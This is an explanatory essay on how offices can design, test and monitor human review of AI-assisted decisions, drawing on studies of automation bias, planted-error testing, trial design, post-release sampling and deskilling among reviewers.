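Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and explanations and training have not solved the problem. Second, the policies let agencies defend flawed algorithms by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official may then take the blame for the algorithm's mistakes.

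In 2017, the US destroyer John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) explains that a notice showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

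Under Green's proposal, before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Crootof and colleagues share many of Green's doubts, but they think lawmakers must first decide what the person is there to do. They list nine possible roles: correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, taking responsibility, standing in for human values, slowing the process down, preserving a job, and helping users deal with the system. Each role needs a different test. An official whose job is to hear people out may do it well without changing any outcomes, but a clerk whose job is to correct errors has failed if the errors remain.

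This reply is a good defence of rules that exist to guarantee a hearing or an explanation. It is a much weaker defence of an office keeping a reviewer to catch mistakes, because Green doubts that reviewers can catch them. Crootof and colleagues themselves warn that adding a person to a machine creates new tasks that people are known to do badly, such as staying alert for rare errors.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers want to require human involvement when there is significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. Goldenfein objects that much of the evidence on human oversight comes from highly stylised experiments, which may not generalise to real workplaces. Walter (2023) concludes that people should oversee AI only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. An office can follow that advice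 by testing its own reviewers, whether it agrees with Lobel or Goldenfein.

### Do overseers stop a discriminatory AI?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran one of the largest experiments on this question. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes how it worked.

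1. In Italy and Germany, 528 people played the part of applicants for jobs and loans. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models used neither.
3. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They worked alone, with a fair model or with a generic one, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

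The researchers warned professionals who had the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed it as often as others followed the fair model. Professionals working alone had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led professionals to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

Automation bias does not explain this result, because even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following either model. They lost most of the benefit of the AI's predictions, and their choices still reflected some of its bias.

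The experiment may make overseers look worse than they are, because the researchers paid them for performance and not for fairness. The generic models predicted performance better than the fair ones, with an accuracy of about 91% compared with 85%. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. An office that wants reviewers to stop discrimination therefore has to make that part of their job and judge their work by it.

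People sometimes follow a biased AI closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants choosing whom to interview mirrored the bias in simulated AI recommendations. They did not reliably filter out the bias, so an office can't count on reviewers to make up for an AI it hasn't tested for bias.

### Designing the reviewer's job

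Reviewers usually catch more errors if they form a view before they see the AI's answer. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites studies of tasks from data annotation to programming in which seeing AI output measurably changed people's work. In both the Los Angeles trial and the study by Shi and colleagues, people working alone were right more often on the questions the AI got wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends requiring reviewers to make an independent judgement first.

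However, a reviewer who judges first has to do the whole job, so most of the time savings are lost. An office could limit this kind of review to the points where a mistake does most harm, plus a random sample of other files. The sample would also show how accurate its staff are without help.

Reviewers also need enough time. Green points out that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A manager can calculate whether a quota leaves room for a real check. If a file has seven marks and it takes 20 seconds to open and read each cited page, the reviewer needs at least two minutes and 20 seconds. In six hours, a reviewer could check about 150 such files. A quota of 400 would leave 54 seconds for each, so even a conscientious reviewer would have to skip pages.

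Evidence is probably more useful to a reviewer than an explanation, because the reviewer can compare the AI's answer with a cited page, like those in the Los Angeles trial. The professionals in the European experiment saw how each characteristic had affected the AI's rating, but the generic model still influenced them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Crootof and colleagues also cite an experiment in which warnings about an algorithm's accuracy had only limited effects.

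The reviewer also needs the power to correct the AI. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish set-ups by how much the person can influence the result. With the least influence, a clerk could only accept or stop the AI's decision. With more, the clerk could make the final choice after the AI had finished, or work back and forth with it, for example by telling it to search again for a payment date. Chiodo and colleagues think working back and forth has the most potential for reliability but makes responsibility harder to assign. A record of what the clerk asked and what the AI returned would help with that.

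Overriding the AI should be no harder or riskier for the reviewer than accepting its answer. If reviewers must give a written reason only when they override, a busy reviewer will be tempted to accept. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends documenting the reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If managers treat a wrong override as the reviewer's mistake but a wrong acceptance as the computer's, the safest choice is always to accept.

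But reviewers who are free to override the AI do not always do so correctly, as the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study showed. Participants in the European experiment asked for better guidance on when to depart from the AI. An office could show its reviewers past overrides that turned out right and others that turned out wrong.

### Planted errors and feedback

A reviewer is hard to test when the AI is accurate, because there are few errors to catch. If the AI is right on 99% of files, about ten of every 1,000 files a reviewer checks will contain errors. If the reviewer catches six of those ten, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

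The office can get a better estimate by planting errors. It might change the AI's mark on 50 files from "not satisfied" to "satisfied" and see how many the reviewer corrects. If the reviewer corrects 30, the true catch rate is probably between about 45% and 74%. The office must restore the right marks before any decision takes effect, so that the test can't harm anyone.

Planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, because a reviewer who catches an obviously absurd date may still miss a subtle conflict between two documents. Even then, the test may overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. In this example, planting raises the number of errors from about ten in 1,000 files to about 60, and reviewers who meet errors more often may look harder. They may also change correct answers to wrong ones more often, so the office should check their other changes.

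These tests also give reviewers feedback, which is otherwise scarce in this work. Participants in the European experiment said that without feedback they couldn't judge whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis showed that the evidence that feedback improves teams is tentative, but an office that plants errors already knows the answers and can tell reviewers within days.

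### How a failing check shows itself

An approval rate near 100% is a common warning sign, but it can also mean that the AI is nearly always right. The office therefore has to compare the override rate with the AI's error rate. Suppose a careful re-reading shows that the AI gets 7% of marks wrong, while reviewers change only 1%. Even if every change is right, they are catching only one error in seven.

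Very short review times are easier to interpret, because someone who accepts a file with seven citations in 15 seconds has not read seven pages. The office can also check whether reviewers open the cited pages and whether they take longer when the AI is wrong. A reviewer who spends the same few seconds on right and wrong answers probably isn't noticing the difference. But reviewers can open a page without reading it, so the office can use these records to identify bad checks, but not to confirm that a check is good.

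Frequent disagreement with the AI doesn't prove that the human check works well either. The professionals in the European experiment rejected a large share of the AI's recommendations but still let some of its bias through.

### Testing before release

An office can start with a silent run, in which the AI processes the same files as staff but nobody deciding a case sees its answers. This adds no risk for the people affected by the decisions. A separate panel then establishes the right answers for a random sample of the files, which shows how accurate the AI and the staff each are and how often they make the same mistakes.

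Next, the office randomly assigns some reviewers to use the AI and others to work without it, and records what the AI alone would have answered on every file. This compares the person, the AI and the two together without letting the AI decide a case. It works for documents, where the right answer doesn't depend on the decision, but not for bail, where a judge's decision changes what the defendant can do.

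The size of the trial depends on the comparison. When the office compares the team with the AI alone, only the marks that reviewers change affect the result. If 60% of these overrides are right, the office needs about 200 of them for an 80% chance of showing that they do more good than harm. If reviewers override 5% of marks, the trial needs about 4,000 marks, or about 570 files with seven marks each.

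Comparing the team with unaided staff can take far more marks. Detecting an improvement from 88% to 93% would take about 540 marks in each group, but detecting one from 93% to 94% would take about 9,500. These figures apply only if every mark is independent. One reviewer's marks tend to resemble each other, so a real trial needs more marks and, above all, more reviewers.

If the team does well enough, the office can release the system in stages, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions.

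### Why a short trial can mislead

People change how they use an AI as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this change. The paper defines four effects, illustrated here with an invented example in which four groups of clerks have their accuracy measured on the same day, six months after the AI arrives.

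| Clerks' experience with the AI | Accuracy that day |
|---|---|
| Have never used it | 85% |
| Use it for the first time that day | 91% |
| Have used it throughout | 87% |
| Used it until the day before, now work without it | 82% |

The immediate effect is a gain of six percentage points, from 85% to 91%. The habituation effect, which comes from repeated use, is a loss of four points, from 91% to 87%. Together they give the global effect, a gain of two points. The skilling effect is the difference between clerks who have just lost the AI and those who never had it, here a loss of three points. A one-afternoon trial would show only the immediate effect.

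People may also make worse decisions with the AI at first, then improve as they learn to use it. In that case, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic practice before live use. When the benefit shrinks instead, they recommend interviews to find out whether people are relying on the AI too much or ignoring it. Planted errors could also help, since a drop in the share people catch would suggest too much reliance. More reversals of the AI's right answers would suggest too little.

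Long trials can also mislead if researchers decide case by case whether to show the AI's answer. Each reviewer then sees the AI's answer only some of the time, so habits develop less than in daily use. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, reviewers become more likely to agree with the AI the more they use it, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and constant use raises agreement by ten percentage points. Reviewers gain nine points of accuracy by agreeing with right answers and lose one by agreeing with wrong ones, for a net gain of eight. A trial that shows the AI's answer in half the cases would measure a gain of only about four points.

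In this model, growing automation bias makes the team more accurate because the AI is usually right, but reviewers also catch fewer of the AI's errors. An office that tracks only overall accuracy could see its results improve while the human check disappears. If reviewers instead start to ignore the AI after seeing its mistakes, the same kind of trial overstates the long-run benefit.

The Wisconsin bail trial involved one judge and randomised, case by case, whether the judge saw a score. Its researchers found no sign that seeing scores in earlier cases affected the judge's later decisions, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

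Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by giving some people the AI throughout the trial, giving others no access, and having the rest start or stop using it on different dates. A trial with five periods needs at least ten people to cover every pattern, and reliable estimates can take far more. In one set of simulations where repeated use had a strong effect, their design needed about 175 or more people to estimate the overall benefit better than case-by-case randomisation did.

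Few offices have that many reviewers. A smaller office could randomly choose some staff to work without the AI for six months and compare them with the rest. It would learn the AI's overall effect, but not how much of it came from habit.

### Monitoring after release

Suppose a court clears 30,000 files a year with the AI and a reviewer. Someone re-reads a random 300 of the cleared files and finds no errors. If 1% of all cleared files were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So the court can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but nearly 300 of the year's files could still be wrong.

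This limit is roughly three divided by the number of files re-read. To lower it to 0.1%, or 30 files a year, the court would have to re-read 3,000 files and find no errors. If the court found one error among the original 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or roughly 475 files a year.

The person who re-reads the files can miss errors too. If they notice only 80% of them, re-reading 300 files gives about as much assurance as reading 240 perfectly, and the limit rises to 1.25%, or 375 files. The re-reader should therefore have much more time and not see the marks made by the AI or the first reviewer. Re-reading 300 files would take 70 hours at 14 minutes a file, the pace of the Los Angeles students who followed the written guidelines.

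Spreading the sample over the year gives 25 files a month, which is too few to detect most sudden changes. If the error rate jumped from 1% to 5%, that month's sample would still have about a 28% chance of containing no errors. The court should re-read extra files whenever something changes, such as the format of a large creditor's papers.

Monitoring also has to include a sample of the files that skip the human check. If the AI sends reviewers only the files it is unsure about, they will never see the mistakes it makes confidently. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, so appointing competent reviewers is not enough.

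### What to retest when the model changes

A new model can be more accurate overall but worse on one kind of case. Before switching, an office should run both the old and new models on a few hundred files with known answers that it has withheld from the vendor. *Beyond accuracy* recommends fixing the exact model version for such comparisons and repeating unchanged runs over the same period. The repeats show how much the answers vary when nothing has been changed.

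Suppose the old version gives different answers on six marks when the office runs it twice, while the new version differs from the old on 40. Most of those 40 changes are probably due to the update. If 25 are improvements and 15 are new errors, the total improves, but if 12 of the 15 errors involve the date of last payment, the update has created a serious problem with one requirement. The office should read every changed answer and compare the totals.

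The office should then measure the reviewers' catch rate and false override rate again, using planted errors that resemble the new model's mistakes. If the AI decides which files reach a person, it must also check whether the update has changed that selection. A change to the instructions, the search settings or the reviewer's screen can matter as much as a new model. After a major change, it is safest to do another silent run and return to the first stage of release.

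### Keeping people able to do the work

Reviewers who rarely work without AI may get worse at working without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after.

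The result is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the AI caused the decline. The study was observational and the two groups of patients differed. It also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how many growths they find. The average number of advanced adenomas they found hardly changed.

If the decline is real, it could also distort trials of AI. Zhou reports that across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. The study raises the question of whether part of that gap arose because using AI had already made doctors worse at working without it. Zhou considers this hard to support without a closer look at how each trial worked.

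The trials with law students were too short to show whether lawyers lose skill in the same way. According to The Decoder, experts responding to the Polish study recommended training, performance monitoring and regular practice without AI.

An office can combine practice and monitoring by giving every reviewer some randomly chosen files to handle without AI and tracking their accuracy. New staff could handle whole files unaided before they start checking the AI's work. This need not take much time. In the Los Angeles trial, students without the assistant took about a minute and a half longer per file. At that rate, a court with 30,000 files a year would need about 38 extra hours to handle 5% of them without AI.
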